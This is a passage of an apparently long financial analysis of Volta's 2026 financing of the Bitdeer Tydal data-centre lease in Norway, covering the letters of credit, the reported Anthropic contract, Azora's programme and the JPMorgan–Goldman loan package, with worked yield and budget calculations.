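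According to Palmer, the $1.3 billion in letters of credit equals 28 per cent of the 16-year contract, or nearly four and a half years of average rent. Because the early rents are lower, it would cover a little over the first five years, and it is almost half of the ten-year firm commitment. If the letters kept their full value, they would also be enough to cover the rent for years seven to ten, about $1.17 billion. Those years matter because Volta's contract with Anthropic lasts only six years, according to The Next Web. However, letters of credit for leases often shrink as the tenant builds a payment record, and Bitdeer did not disclose whether these would.

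Landlords of AI data centres have more often relied on a technology company for backing, as Nscale's landlord in Texas did with Nvidia. On Bitdeer's results call on 10 August, an analyst asked how it had settled on a different arrangement. Haris Basit, Bitdeer's chief strategy officer, would not discuss the alternatives, but said this was the first time such backing had come from someone other than a chip vendor or a large cloud company (Bitdeer, 2026).

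Letters of credit are common in commercial property, but using them on this scale for an AI site is new. They appeal to landlords because a large bank usually has a high credit rating, and its promise to pay, unlike Nvidia's, does not depend on demand for AI chips. Bitdeer also issued no shares or warrants and kept full ownership of the campus, whereas Google expected a stake in return for its guarantee of the Nexus project.

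Volta had to cover the cost of the letters and would need a separate loan to do so. JPMorgan had advised Volta on the lease, and its affiliates were to help arrange the letters. Later in August, the bank began looking for lenders for Volta.

In August the letters were still "anticipated" and subject to conditions. Bitdeer could terminate the lease if Volta missed certain deadlines for providing them, but it did not publish the deadlines or mention any fee that Volta would owe.

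Termination would probably have hurt Volta more than Bitdeer. Bitdeer would have lost some months of rent while it looked for another tenant, but it would have kept four nearly finished halls built to Nvidia's design. Its chief executive, Jihan Wu, said customers were already asking about the campus's other 47 MW. Volta would have lost the building where it had promised to install a customer's chips. It had to raise the money for the letters before it could be sure of keeping the site, so a delay in selling its loans could put the lease at risk.

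### Paying for the rest of the building

Bitdeer estimated in August that it had about $500 million left to spend on construction for Volta, or roughly $4 million per IT megawatt. It described this as much cheaper than building on an empty site. The comparison is generous because it excludes the "hundreds of millions of dollars" that Michael Potter, Bitdeer's chief financial officer, said the company had already invested in the original mine and the AI conversion.

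According to Basit, Bitdeer had ordered all the equipment with long delivery times, and hundreds of people were working on the site. The equipment was due to arrive before the handover dates, and an engineering review had found those dates achievable. The halls would then have to pass commissioning, in which engineers test the power and cooling systems before the customer moves in.

Bitdeer's other sites give some reason to doubt its confidence. In the same month it reported that late electrical components had delayed a mining expansion in Massillon, Ohio, and that it had redesigned its AI project in Knoxville, Tennessee, which it now expected to finish in the third quarter of 2027. Tydal was also its first large AI lease, which gave it good reason to sound confident. Wu told analysts that delivering the project would help establish Bitdeer's credibility as a data-centre builder.

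Money was tight too. At the end of June, Bitdeer had $496.3 million in cash, some of it restricted, and about $197 million in digital assets. It had $1.8 billion of borrowings, with about $517 million due within a year, and had lost $92.3 million in the quarter. It had raised $457 million by selling new shares on the stock market, partly to keep Tydal on schedule, but selling more would further dilute existing shareholders. Potter wanted to pay for the remaining work with a loan to the Tydal project.

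The letters of credit would make that loan much easier to obtain. A lender would normally take the rent and the right to claim on the letters as security, so it could rely largely on JPMorgan's creditworthiness during the years the letters covered.

If Bitdeer borrowed the full $500 million at 8 per cent and repaid the principal in ten equal yearly instalments, it would owe $90 million in the first full year and about $720 million in total. Ninety per cent of Volta's first-year rent is about $210 million, more than twice that first-year payment. The letters, at $1.3 billion, exceed the total Bitdeer would owe, but how much a lender could collect at once would depend on the letters' terms.

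Bitdeer hoped to borrow considerably more than the building needed and spend the rest on other AI projects. The rent would allow this, since at the same interest rate and repayment schedule, a lender that required income of 1.35 times the yearly debt payments could offer about $860 million. But a larger loan would leave less of a cushion if the tenant failed, and Volta can leave after year ten. *Bitdeer Tripled Its Mining Revenue, Lost Money on Every Line* says this right makes a 16-year lease "a different asset to borrow against". A lender would probably want most or all of its principal back before Volta could leave.

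By early August, Bitdeer had hired banks to arrange the financing, but Volta had not yet provided the letters. Until it did, anyone lending against the lease would be relying on a new company's ability to raise billions of dollars.

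## August 2026: Volta's launch, its investors and the Anthropic contract

Ricard Boada and Sofia Gumuzio founded Volta in January 2026 and launched it publicly on 4 August, the day Bitdeer named it as the tenant at Tydal. In *Investing in Volta*, Raghuram and Xu (2026), who work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, explain why their firm bought shares in Volta. They write that the founders previously built up the AI infrastructure business at Brookfield, a large investment firm. They credit Boada, the chief executive, with experience of financing and developing data centres, and Gumuzio with contacts in land and power.

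The founders had less experience running a cloud service, so Volta took over the team and software of Genesis Cloud, which had rented out GPUs in Europe since 2018. By August Volta had about 100 staff in London, Palo Alto and New York, according to StorageReview's *Volta Comes Out of Stealth With a $10B AI Lab Partnership*. Volta said it had more than a gigawatt of potential power capacity across North America and Europe. The Norwegian site would provide about an eighth of that.

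### Who led the $300 million round

Volta raised $300 million at a valuation of $2.4 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, as such figures usually do, the investors bought about an eighth of the company.

Accounts differ on who led the Series A, a start-up's first large round of venture funding. PYMNTS's *Volta Exits Stealth at $2.4 Billion Valuation to Build AI Infrastructure*, which summarises Volta's press release, names four co-leaders: Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm Altimeter, Nvidia and Azora, a Spanish asset manager. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises a16z on Volta's US$300 Million Series A* (2026) names only Andreessen Horowitz and Altimeter as leaders. It lists Nvidia, Dell and Matter Venture Partners as participants and does not mention Azora.

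StorageReview names the same four lead investors as PYMNTS, but for the Series A and an earlier seed round combined. Azora may therefore have led the seed round and put little or nothing into the Series A. Latham & Watkins's account of the Series A is probably more reliable, because the firm advised Andreessen Horowitz on that round.

The lead investors were wary of neoclouds. The Next Web's *Nvidia and Dell back AI cloud startup Volta at a $2.4bn valuation* reports that Andreessen Horowitz had largely avoided them until the founders' record in project finance and power changed its mind. Altimeter's Jamin Ball predicted "so many dead bodies" among neocloud companies.

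The $300 million was also small compared with Volta's commitments. It would cover less than a quarter of the $1.3 billion in letters of credit that Bitdeer wanted, and Volta would also have to pay for chips.

### Nvidia as shareholder and supplier

Nvidia owns part of Volta, and Volta will spend much of its borrowed money on Nvidia's products because it plans to fill the Tydal halls with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Similarly, Michael Dell's family office invested in Volta, and Dell Technologies, the computer maker he founded, will supply the servers.

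Nvidia often does this. The Next Web puts Nvidia's 2026 investments in AI companies at more than $40 billion. In one deal, Nvidia announced that it had invested in Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer that was to install at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

There is a reasonable case for such investments. A few technology giants buy a large share of Nvidia's chips, and some, such as Google, also design their own, so Nvidia has good reason to help other buyers get started. It can also judge better than most banks whether a new company can install and run its systems, and as a shareholder it has a reason to help if something goes wrong.

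Critics call these arrangements circular. In the simplest case, a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a start-up, which spends it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $1 billion of sales, although no money has come from outside the two companies. If demand for AI falls short of expectations, the chipmaker loses sales just as its investments lose value. The Paypers (2026) reports the same worry about the deals that finance OpenAI and Anthropic.

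Volta differs considerably from that simple case. Nvidia supplied an undisclosed part of $300 million, but lenders were to provide most of the money for the chips and be repaid from the customer's fees. Nvidia was therefore not funding its own sales on a large scale.

Nvidia's investment is weak evidence that Volta can repay a loan, which matters to the lenders because they would carry most of the risk. Suppose Nvidia had invested $100 million in Volta and made $1 billion of profit on the chips it sold to Volta. It would be $900 million ahead even if its Volta shares became worthless.

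A guarantee from Nvidia would be much stronger evidence, because Nvidia would lose money if Volta failed to pay. Nvidia gave one to Nscale's landlord in Texas, but Raghuram and Xu say that Volta's Norwegian project has none from Nvidia or from a giant cloud company. Nvidia became more cautious in November, when, according to the analyst Nick Patience, it promised to be "disciplined and selective" in supporting neoclouds and to make commitments that apply only once a neocloud has its own financing and working capacity. Support on those terms would come too late for a company that needs money to open its first site.

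### Could Volta make computing cheaper for start-ups?

Raghuram and Xu describe Volta as a solution to a financing problem. Data-centre lenders want customers with strong credit to sign contracts of about five years, but start-ups typically raise enough money for only 18 months. Start-ups therefore rent whatever capacity is left over, at higher prices, or join a waiting list.

A start-up could get round this if a highly rated company guaranteed its payments, but few can find one that will. Raghuram and Xu write that Volta instead "assembles the credit support, project equity, and debt behind each deployment". Credit support means guarantees and similar promises, such as the letters of credit for Bitdeer. Project equity is cash that investors put into a single project in return for a share of its profits.

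The cost of money noticeably affects the price of computing. Suppose a customer's fees must pay for $1 billion of chips, with interest, in five equal yearly instalments. Each instalment is about $237 million at 6 per cent interest and about $271 million, or 14 per cent more, at 11 per cent. If Volta raises money more cheaply than start-ups' other suppliers, it can therefore offer them a better price by passing on some of the saving.

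But arranging the financing through Volta does not make a start-up more likely to pay. Whoever loses money if the start-up fails will still charge for that risk. To lower the cost of financing, Volta would have to make those losses smaller or more predictable, or find investors who charge less for bearing them.

Renting to many customers would make the losses more predictable. If a site's only customer has a 20 per cent chance of failing, lenders face the same chance of losing all the site's income. If ten such customers each rent a tenth of the site, the average loss is the same, but the chance that half or more of them fail is only about 3 per cent, assuming the failures are unrelated. But AI start-ups depend on many of the same investors and on the same demand for AI, so a slump could ruin several at once.

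To reduce the average loss, Volta would have to find new customers quickly for the chips that a failed start-up leaves behind. The Genesis Cloud software should help, since it was already serving more than 20,000 users, and Volta could divide the chips among many small customers. Finding customers would be hardest in a slump, when other neoclouds would also have spare chips.

Volta also hopes to attract cheaper money from pension funds and similar institutions. It wants them to treat AI data centres like toll roads or power lines, which earn a steady income under long contracts. Such investors usually accept lower returns than venture capitalists, but they may not do so for a data centre whose tenants have enough cash for only 18 months.

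The Norwegian project tests only part of this plan. It cannot show whether lenders would finance a site for dozens of start-ups, because one very large AI developer is taking all the capacity. It could show whether they would finance a site without a guarantee from a technology giant, and at what price. That question was still open on 4 August, when Raghuram and Xu credited Volta with having assembled the debt for Norway. JPMorgan was still approaching lenders more than three weeks later.

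### The $10 billion contract

Volta announced a $10 billion "strategic partnership" with an AI lab it did not name. According to The Paypers, Bloomberg reported the same day that the customer was Anthropic and that the agreement would run for six years.

The contract averages about $1.67 billion a year, seven times the first year's rent. The average works out to $13.8 million for each of the 121 IT megawatts. 22V Research (2026) puts Nscale's and Lambda's recent contracts for Vera Rubin systems at about $16 million per megawatt a year. At that price, six years at Tydal would cost $11.6 billion.

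So Volta's price looks about 14 per cent lower. The comparison is rough, because the figures may be based on different ways of counting megawatts and $10 billion is a round number. But a discount would make sense, since the customer was relying on a supplier that had never opened a data centre.

If the six years begin when Bitdeer hands over each phase, the contract will end in early 2033. It could end somewhat later if they begin after Volta has installed and tested the chips.

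StorageReview notes that Volta did not disclose the number of chips, the deployment schedule or the contract terms. The most important of these terms for lenders are whether the customer must pay for unused capacity and whether it can cancel if Volta delivers late.

Such terms vary widely across Anthropic's other contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend a minimum sum with Google and Amazon and must pay any shortfall. Its contract with Microsoft also has a minimum, but Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Patience reports that Anthropic gained the right to end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda because Lambda missed a lease deadline.

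A minimum like Google's would make Volta's income fairly secure once the site was running. A clause like Lambda's would be dangerous because Volta depends on Bitdeer to finish the building, and could lose the only large customer it has announced if Bitdeer were late. Investors in the loan would normally learn these terms from the confidential memorandum, so they could judge the contract better than the public can.

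### Has anyone confirmed that the customer is Anthropic?

Neither company appears to have done so. Boada would not name the customer, and Anthropic and Bitdeer declined to comment to Bloomberg. Wowtale's *Volta Announces $10B AI Infrastructure Deal, Reportedly With Anthropic* says The Times also linked Anthropic to the project. It notes, however, that the customer's name and the six-year term both come from press reports. Later articles often state them as fact without new evidence.

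Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October. The filing and its amendments describe many of the company's suppliers but do not confirm the Volta deal. This is only weak evidence against Bloomberg's account, because a contract of this size could easily go unnamed. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the 10 November version with the filings of Anthropic's business partners and found that Anthropic nowhere named Akamai, a cloud company to which it had committed about $11.6 billion. Akamai named Anthropic in its own filings, but Volta is privately held and does not publish such reports.

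The contract also fits Anthropic's wider effort to secure more computing. Anthropic said in its filing that its customers consistently wanted more computing than it could supply, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). After the end of June, it took on about $245 billion of further minimum commitments through new or amended agreements. A company that short of capacity might well buy from an untested supplier, especially one that expected to open within months.

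Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments totalled $895.4 billion by early November, according to Sean. Volta's $10 billion would be about 1 per cent of that. Anthropic could probably manage without Tydal, but Volta's first project could not repay its lenders without Anthropic or another customer on similar terms.

### Azora's $5 billion and JPMorgan's $5 billion

At its launch, Volta also announced a $5 billion "AI Infrastructure Program" with Azora, which manages more than $20 billion of property and infrastructure. JPMorgan's loan package, reported three weeks later, was for the same amount. The Next Web pointed out that nobody had said whether JPMorgan was raising the money for the Azora programme or whether this was a separate $5 billion.

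The Next Web had earlier described Azora's programme as a pool of money from a mix of banks to finance Volta's customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta* also describes it as a pool to help customers pay for chips. If these descriptions are right, the programme would be a form of lending, and JPMorgan might only have been finding the lenders.

Raghuram and Xu, however, write that Azora's programme is for project equity, "alongside senior infrastructure debt led by international banks". The Next Web may have combined the programme with the planned bank loans.

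Other evidence mostly supports Raghuram and Xu. Volta calls the programme "non-dilutive", meaning that Azora's money does not reduce existing shareholders' stakes in Volta. That would also be true of a loan, but Economía Digital's *El nuevo negocio de Azora con Nvidia* (2026) describes Azora as investing directly in Nvidia GPUs and becoming a landlord of AI chips. A landlord owns what it rents out, so this sounds more like equity than lending.

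The two sums also seem to be for different sites. UKTN, a technology news site, reports that Azora's money is for the "next generation" of Volta's data centres, and Verdict reports that it is for the "next wave". JPMorgan's package was to start with Norway. The title of the company's press release, Volta (2026), also lists the $10 billion partnership and the Azora programme separately.

| | Azora's programme | JPMorgan's package |
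|---|---|---|
| First made public | 4 August, by Volta | 27 August, by unnamed sources |
| Likely form | Project equity | Loans |
| Sites | Future ones | Norway first |
| What investors receive | A share of each project's profits | Interest and their money back |
| Order of payment | After the lenders | Before the owners |

These are therefore most likely two separate sums, with Azora becoming a part-owner of later projects. In the earlier invented example, the project's owners put in $150 million and received about $270 million over five years. If Azora had supplied $120 million of the $150 million, it would have received about $216 million, and Volta would have received about $54 million plus any fee for running the site. Volta's shareholders would keep the same percentage of Volta, but Volta would own much less of the project.

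It is less clear whether the whole $5 billion is equity. If equity made up 15 per cent of each project's cost, as in that example, $5 billion of equity would support about $33 billion of data centres. The $5 billion is nearly a quarter of everything Azora manages. Azora may be planning to raise much of the money from other investors, or the $5 billion may include some of the bank debt. Volta did not publish how much Azora had firmly committed.

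The distinction matters to lenders because equity takes the first losses. If a project costs $1 billion and its owners supply $150 million, its value can fall by 15 per cent before the lenders' $850 million is at risk. If the $150 million were another bank loan with an equal claim, any fall in value would leave the project worth less than its debts.

Raghuram and Xu say that Volta had assembled project equity for Norway, but they do not say how much or who provided it. Azora may have supplied some of it separately from the programme. Before JPMorgan could expect investors to buy the loans, it would have to show them how much money the owners were putting in.

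## 27 August to 14 October 2026: the $5 billion loan is offered to investors

When the news came out on 27 August, JPMorgan was only gauging lenders' interest. The public knew how much the bank hoped to raise and which site would come first, but not the interest rate, the repayment date or what lenders could claim if Volta failed to pay. The Next Web expected lenders to ask first about the gap between the lease, which Volta could not leave for ten years, and the customer contract, which would last six.

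By 12 October, when Bloomberg reported the terms, a formal sale was under way. Goldman Sachs was now leading it with JPMorgan, and the package had become two loans.

A second lead bank brings its own list of investors and shares the loss if a guaranteed loan does not sell. Goldman may also have been involved since the summer. It fits Bitdeer's earlier description of the second, unnamed bank behind the letters of credit as a "top-tier global financial institution", and one of the two loans Goldman was now selling would pay for those letters.

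### Two loans on the same terms

*不予兜底！高盛、摩根大通拒绝承销11%高息AI芯片贷，AI融资风险谁来接？*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, combines Bloomberg's report with figures from PitchBook LCD, a data service that tracks leveraged loans. The two loans totalled $5.012 billion.

| | Chip loan | Deposit loan |
|---|---|---|
| Amount Volta would owe | $3.712 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Use of the money | About 36,000 Nvidia GPUs | Cash behind the letters of credit |
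| Length | Six years | Six years |
| Spread over SOFR | 6.25 to 6.50 points | 6.25 to 6.50 points |
| Price per $100 | $97 to $98 | $97 to $98 |
| Cash raised at that price | $3.60 to $3.64 billion | $1.26 to $1.27 billion |
| Credit rating | None | None |
| The banks' promise | Best efforts | Underwritten |

The chip loan works out at about $103,000 per GPU. This isn't the price of a chip, because the loan presumably also has to cover servers and networking equipment, and Volta's owners may be paying part of the bill themselves. The building's 121 megawatts of IT capacity is enough for that many chips, allowing about 3.4 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the other equipment.

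Because of the issue discount, Volta would receive between $100 million and $150 million less than it owed.

The deposit loan is formally a first-lien term loan C. "First lien" means that its lenders have first claim on whatever assets secure it. Borrowers often use the letter C for a loan whose proceeds will be kept in a bank account to back letters of credit.

### How the deposit loan would protect the landlord

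Bitdeer had asked for the letters because its tenant was so new. The money behind them would move in several steps:

1. Investors buy the $1.3 billion loan at 97 to 98 cents on the dollar.
2. Volta deposits the cash with the banks that issue the letters. If those banks want the full $1.3 billion, Volta has to find another $26 million to $39 million, because the discounted loan does not raise enough.
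3. The banks issue the letters to Bitdeer's subsidiary.
4. Volta pays its rent, and the interest on both loans, from Anthropic's fees. The deposit stays where it is.
5. If Volta misses a rent payment, Bitdeer claims the money from the banks. They must pay even if Volta is insolvent.
6. The banks take the same amount out of the deposit.
7. Volta still owes its investors $1.3 billion, but there is now less cash behind the debt.

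The table below assumes that Volta has repaid none of the principal and that Bitdeer claims only the rent it is owed, starting with the first year's $233 million.

| | Rent paid on time | One year's rent missed | Letters used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdeer has claimed | Nothing | $233 million | $1,300 million |
| Cash left in the deposit | $1,300 million | $1,067 million | Nothing |
| Volta owes the deposit lenders | $1,300 million | $1,300 million | $1,300 million |
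| Debt with no cash behind it | Nothing | $233 million | $1,300 million |

The deposit lenders therefore bear the loss. Bitdeer loses nothing until it has used up the letters, and the issuing banks are covered as long as the deposit matches what they have promised. If Bitdeer found another tenant after one missed year and gave the letters back, the deposit lenders could expect about 82 cents on the dollar. They would have to recover the rest from Volta's other assets, and how much they got would depend largely on whether they shared the chips as security with the chip lenders or were repaid only after them.

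If Bitdeer could claim more than the missed rent, such as compensation for losing its tenant, the cash could run out much faster. The deposit lenders would therefore need to read the letters as carefully as their own loan agreement.

The deposit would also benefit the chip lenders. If Anthropic stopped paying, claims on the letters could cover the rent at the deposit lenders' expense while Volta looked for another customer, provided that the lease treated rent from the banks as rent from Volta.

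The deposit loan also falls due after six years, but Volta must rent the building for at least ten. Volta could not simply repay the loan from the deposit in 2032, because the banks would still need the deposit for as long as their letters were in force. Unless Bitdeer had accepted smaller letters by then, Volta would have to borrow again or repay the loan from other money.

### What a yield above 11 per cent implies

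The loans offered yields of 11.21 to 11.75 per cent. Subtracting the spread and the yearly value of the discount from each yield gives the benchmark rate that the calculation must have used:

**11.21 − 6.25 − (100 − 98) ÷ 4 = 4.46 per cent**

**11.75 − 6.50 − (100 − 97) ÷ 4 = 4.50 per cent**

The two answers nearly match, so the lower yield evidently goes with the narrower spread and the higher price. An exact calculation over the full six years, with interest paid once a year and the principal repaid at the end, gives 4.48 and 4.53 per cent. The benchmark was therefore about 4.5 per cent, though it may not have been SOFR on the day of the sale. Analysts often use the rate markets expect over the life of a loan. Quarterly interest payments also push a quoted yield up slightly.

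At that benchmark, Volta would pay 10.75 to 11 per cent interest on the face value of its debt. Interest on the chip loan would be roughly $400 million a year if the loan were fully drawn and none of it repaid. The deposit loan would add $140 million to $143 million a year.

Reassuring the landlord this way is expensive. If the deposit earned 4 per cent, Volta would get back $52 million a year, leaving a net cost of about $90 million before any fees for the letters. That would add nearly two-fifths to the first year's rent. A guarantee from Nvidia or Google might have saved Volta much of this cost, though perhaps in exchange for shares.

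*不再兜底 高盛摩通拒絕承銷一筆SI晶片貸款*, in the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞), put the yields among the highest in the market for AI leveraged loans. CoreWeave's summer loan, which had itself needed better terms to attract investors, yielded about 10.44 per cent. The same subtraction for that loan gives a benchmark of about 4.2 per cent. If both loans' yields were calculated the same way, between a quarter and a third of the difference between them came from a higher benchmark, which would have affected any borrower. The rest, between half a point and a full point, came from Volta's wider spread, partly offset at the bottom of the range by a smaller discount.

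Semafor reported in June that investors were discussing 8.75 to 9 per cent for debt that relied on Anthropic alone. Volta was offering 2.2 to 3 percentage points more. Some of that gap may reflect a change in the market between June and October. The rest would have to compensate investors for the risks that Bitdeer would finish late, that Volta would be unable to run the site, or that Anthropic had a right to cancel.

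On 9 October, according to 李, Amanda Lynam and her fellow credit strategists at Goldman forecast that about 5 per cent of US leveraged loans, which are loans to riskier borrowers, would default in 2027. They expected lenders to recover about 56 cents on the dollar, down from 64 cents in 2022. Losing 44 cents on the dollar on 5 per cent of loans works out to an average loss of 2.2 per cent a year. By the four-year rule, Volta was offering 6.75 to 7.25 percentage points above the benchmark, about three times that loss.

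With the same recovery, the chance of default would have to be around 15 per cent a year for losses to cancel out that extra return. Investors may have thought default was less likely than that, since they also charge for uncertainty, and there was no record of defaults by companies like Volta to estimate the odds from. Six-year-old AI chips might also sell for far less than the assets behind an average leveraged loan, in which case a smaller chance of default would cancel out the extra return.

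### Why the partial guarantee mattered to Volta

Banks normally underwrite a whole package of this kind, according to 信報財經新聞. JPMorgan and Goldman underwrote only the deposit loan, about 26 per cent of the total. Bloomberg called this a rare move.

The guaranteed loan was of limited use to Volta without the other loan. The deposit would let Volta keep the lease, but with no chips in the building, Anthropic would have nothing to pay for. Volta would still owe about $233 million in rent for the first full year and $140 million in interest on the deposit loan, which together exceed the $300 million it raised from investors in August.

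The banks would have been sensible to make the deposit loan conditional on Volta raising the money for its chips. If they did, the guarantee protected Volta even less than it seems to, because a failed sale of the chip loan could have stopped both loans.

The loan sale could also have partly failed. If investors had ordered only $3 billion of the chip loan and the banks had cut it to that amount, it would have paid for about 6,900 fewer GPUs, assuming the same debt per chip. Volta would then have needed more money from its owners, or credit from its suppliers, to give Anthropic everything it had promised. Nvidia and Dell had reason to help because they would have lost sales if the project shrank.

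The banks were probably willing to guarantee the deposit loan because, if unsold, it could tie up far less of their cash than an unsold chip loan. If nobody bought the deposit loan, they would lend Volta $1.3 billion, and Volta would deposit the money with whichever banks issued the letters. If JPMorgan and Goldman issued them, the cash would stay with the two banks unless Bitdeer made a claim. They would still be exposed to Volta, but much as if they had issued the letters without asking for a deposit. If the chip loan went unsold, the banks would have to pay out some $3.6 billion for equipment and wait up to six years to get it back.

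The two loans may have the same price because both depend on Volta keeping its customer. The loan backed by cash ought to be safer than the one that depends on ageing chips, but the deposit is only safe while Volta pays its rent. Volta would be most likely to miss its rent after losing its customer, when the chip loan would also go unpaid. Identical terms may also have been simpler to sell, particularly if the banks wanted the same investors to buy both loans.

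### Fear of unsold debt, or ordinary caution

The banks did not explain their decision, so any account of their reasons is an inference. 李 thinks they deliberately separated arranging a loan from bearing its risk, because they still wanted their fees but feared being left with a chip loan nobody would buy.

JPMorgan had reason to fear that. In October 2025 it led a group of 11 banks that agreed to lend Qualtrics, a survey-software company, $5.3 billion to buy Press Ganey Forsta, which surveys patients for hospitals. According to Briefs, a business newsletter, the banks spent months looking for buyers for the debt and gave up in March. That left them with paper losses of more than $500 million, over 9 per cent of the debt.

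The same percentage loss on Volta's chip loan would be about $350 million. Even a 5 per cent fee, the top of the usual range, would bring in about $186 million, little more than half of that loss.

JPMorgan was also among the banks struggling to sell Oracle-linked debt. It and MUFG needed to spread a $38 billion package for sites in Texas and Wisconsin among more lenders, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*. Some banks had reportedly tried to sell their portions at a discount to non-bank buyers. The article also reports that some institutions were reaching their internal limits on exposure to one kind of risk. A bank near such a limit may refuse to guarantee a loan it considers sound, because any part it failed to sell could push it over the limit.

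JPMorgan's exposure to AI was wider than its data-centre loans. Its chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said the exposure had spread to construction lending, the stock market and the credit lines that companies use for daily expenses, 李 reports. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026) reports that by late November the bank was looking for investors to take on some of the credit risk of AI loans it would keep. In these deals, called synthetic risk transfers, the bank pays investors to bear part of the loss if borrowers default. The bank is unlikely to have wanted several billion dollars more of the same risk six weeks earlier.

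The other explanation is that the banks would have chosen a best-efforts sale for any borrower like Volta, which was nine months old and had never opened a data centre. If this was their only reason, they would have guaranteed a similar loan for an established company, and their decision is weak evidence about the market for AI debt.

The guarantee on the deposit loan shows that the banks would accept some exposure to Volta, but it is not conclusive, because that loan was much cheaper for them to keep.

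The first explanation still seems somewhat stronger. If the banks had worried only about lending to a new borrower, they could have underwritten the loan and relied on price flex. JPMorgan and Goldman were already offering more than 11 per cent and still did not promise the money. JPMorgan had also been talking to lenders since August, and would probably have been more willing to guarantee the chip loan if those lenders had been eager. But Volta's short history must have been part of why investors were hard to find, so the two explanations overlap a good deal.

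### The credit-rating provision

On 13 October, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) reported in *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* that the debt came with a credit-rating provision. They present the provision and the high interest rates as signs that lenders were nervous.

A loan agreement can require the borrower to obtain a rating by a certain date after the loan closes, often with a higher spread if it fails to do so. It can also lower the spread after a rating upgrade and raise it after a downgrade. Some provisions depend on the customer's rating instead of the loan's. If the customer's rating fell below a set level, the project might have to keep more cash in reserve or repay its lenders faster.

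An obligation to obtain a rating seems the most likely form here, because CLO managers objected to both loans being unrated. A CLO that bought the loan could then expect it to count as a rated asset soon. If, for example, the spread on both loans were half a point higher until Volta got its rating, Volta would pay about $25 million more a year during that time.

A low rating might make the loans harder for CLOs to hold, since their rules usually limit the share of very low-rated debt in the pool. Existing holders might then want to sell. A provision that only required Volta to obtain a rating would not protect them from this, but one that raised the spread after a poor rating would partly compensate them.

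A provision linked to Anthropic's rating would also make sense, because Anthropic's payments were to cover nearly everything Volta owed. According to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026), the Financial Times reported in mid-October that KBRA, a smaller American agency, rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade. KBRA had relied on selected data from Anthropic. Its rating is better than none, but it doesn't let investors check the figures themselves.

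The banks could have avoided some of the trouble by getting the loans rated before offering them, as CoreWeave had done. They may not have had time, since a rating agency would have needed to study a new company, an unfinished building and a confidential customer contract. The banks may also have expected a rating low enough to make the loans harder to sell.

### Investors' choices before the deadline

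Investors had until 5 p.m. in New York on 14 October to commit to the chip loan. CLOs were reluctant to buy it because it had no rating, so the banks needed other buyers. Private credit funds and insurers were candidates, since they often hold loans to repayment and depend less on public ratings. 李 notes that Apollo, Blackstone and Japanese life insurers were all putting money into AI infrastructure. But such investors had limits. Blue Owl, a large private credit firm, had failed to attract outside money for a $4 billion data-centre project for CoreWeave.

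Selling the debt to private credit funds may not remove all the risk from the banking system. The Bank of England has warned that banks can remain exposed because they lend to the funds that buy such debt. If Volta defaulted, a fund holding the debt would take the loss first, but a large enough loss could leave it unable to repay its own bank.

Volta was also competing with a far larger borrower for investors willing to take much the same risk. According to 李, citing the capital-markets publication IFR, banks began selling a $42 billion senior secured loan on 5 October to pay for Anthropic's chips, with Broadcom's backing. EconoTimes describes a proposal for a further $18 billion of junior debt. Investors that limited how much Anthropic-dependent debt they held could reach that limit with the Broadcom-backed loan instead of Volta's.

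Investors who chose Volta would have less financial information about Anthropic than they might want. Some investors had turned down Anthropic's unguaranteed debt in June because they could not see detailed accounts, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*. Anthropic's public share-sale filing would not appear until twelve days after Volta's deadline, so Volta's lenders had to commit for six years before seeing the accounts, unless Anthropic had shared them privately. Cautious investors had some reason to wait, but the site's opening date made it hard for Volta to delay.

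Investors had some reason to buy the loan. Rich Privorotsky of Goldman, which was being paid to sell it, drew on comments by Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, to argue that demand for computing still exceeded supply and that leading AI developers with large revenues could afford expensive financing. If he was right, Anthropic would need the Norwegian chips and could easily pay for them, and lenders would earn over 11 per cent for accepting the risk of a new company between them and Anthropic.

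The banks could still change the terms after seeing the orders. Each extra quarter-point of spread on the two loans would cost Volta about $12.5 million a year, and each cent off the price would reduce the cash it received at closing by about $50 million. The banks had not promised to cover any shortfall in orders for the chip loan at 5 p.m.

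## What lenders had to judge: whether the project can repay

Investors considering the chip loan could read the banks' confidential forecast of the project's income. Outsiders can make a rougher forecast, because the largest items are public or easy to calculate. By that estimate, Anthropic's fees would cover the loans and the rent with a fair amount to spare once the site ran at full capacity. A late opening would quickly use up that margin, and without Anthropic the lenders would depend on what someone else would pay to rent ageing chips.

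### A budget for the first full year

Volta's repayment schedule is not public. The simplest assumption is that it repays the chip loan like a mortgage, in six equal yearly payments. Each payment covers the interest on the remaining debt, and whatever is left over reduces the debt. For a loan L at a yearly interest rate r over n years:

**yearly payment = L × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)**

Repaying $3.712 billion over six years at 11 per cent interest requires annual payments of about $877 million. In the first year, $408 million of that is interest.

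| Item | First full year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fees | +$1,667 million | $10 billion spread evenly over six years, with every chip working |
| Chip loan | −$877 million | Six equal yearly payments at 11 per cent |
| Deposit loan | −$143 million | Interest only, at 11 per cent |
| Rent and service fee | −$233 million | All four halls open from the start |
| **Left after loans and rent** | **$414 million** | |
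| Electricity | −$51 million | Full power at the average price Bitdeer paid in the second quarter |
| Staff, repairs and insurance | −$50 million | A guess, since Volta has published no figure |
| Interest earned on the deposit | +$52 million | 4 per cent on $1.3 billion |
| **Left for tax, bank fees and owners** | **$365 million** | |

Anthropic's fees could therefore fall by more than a fifth before the project ran short.

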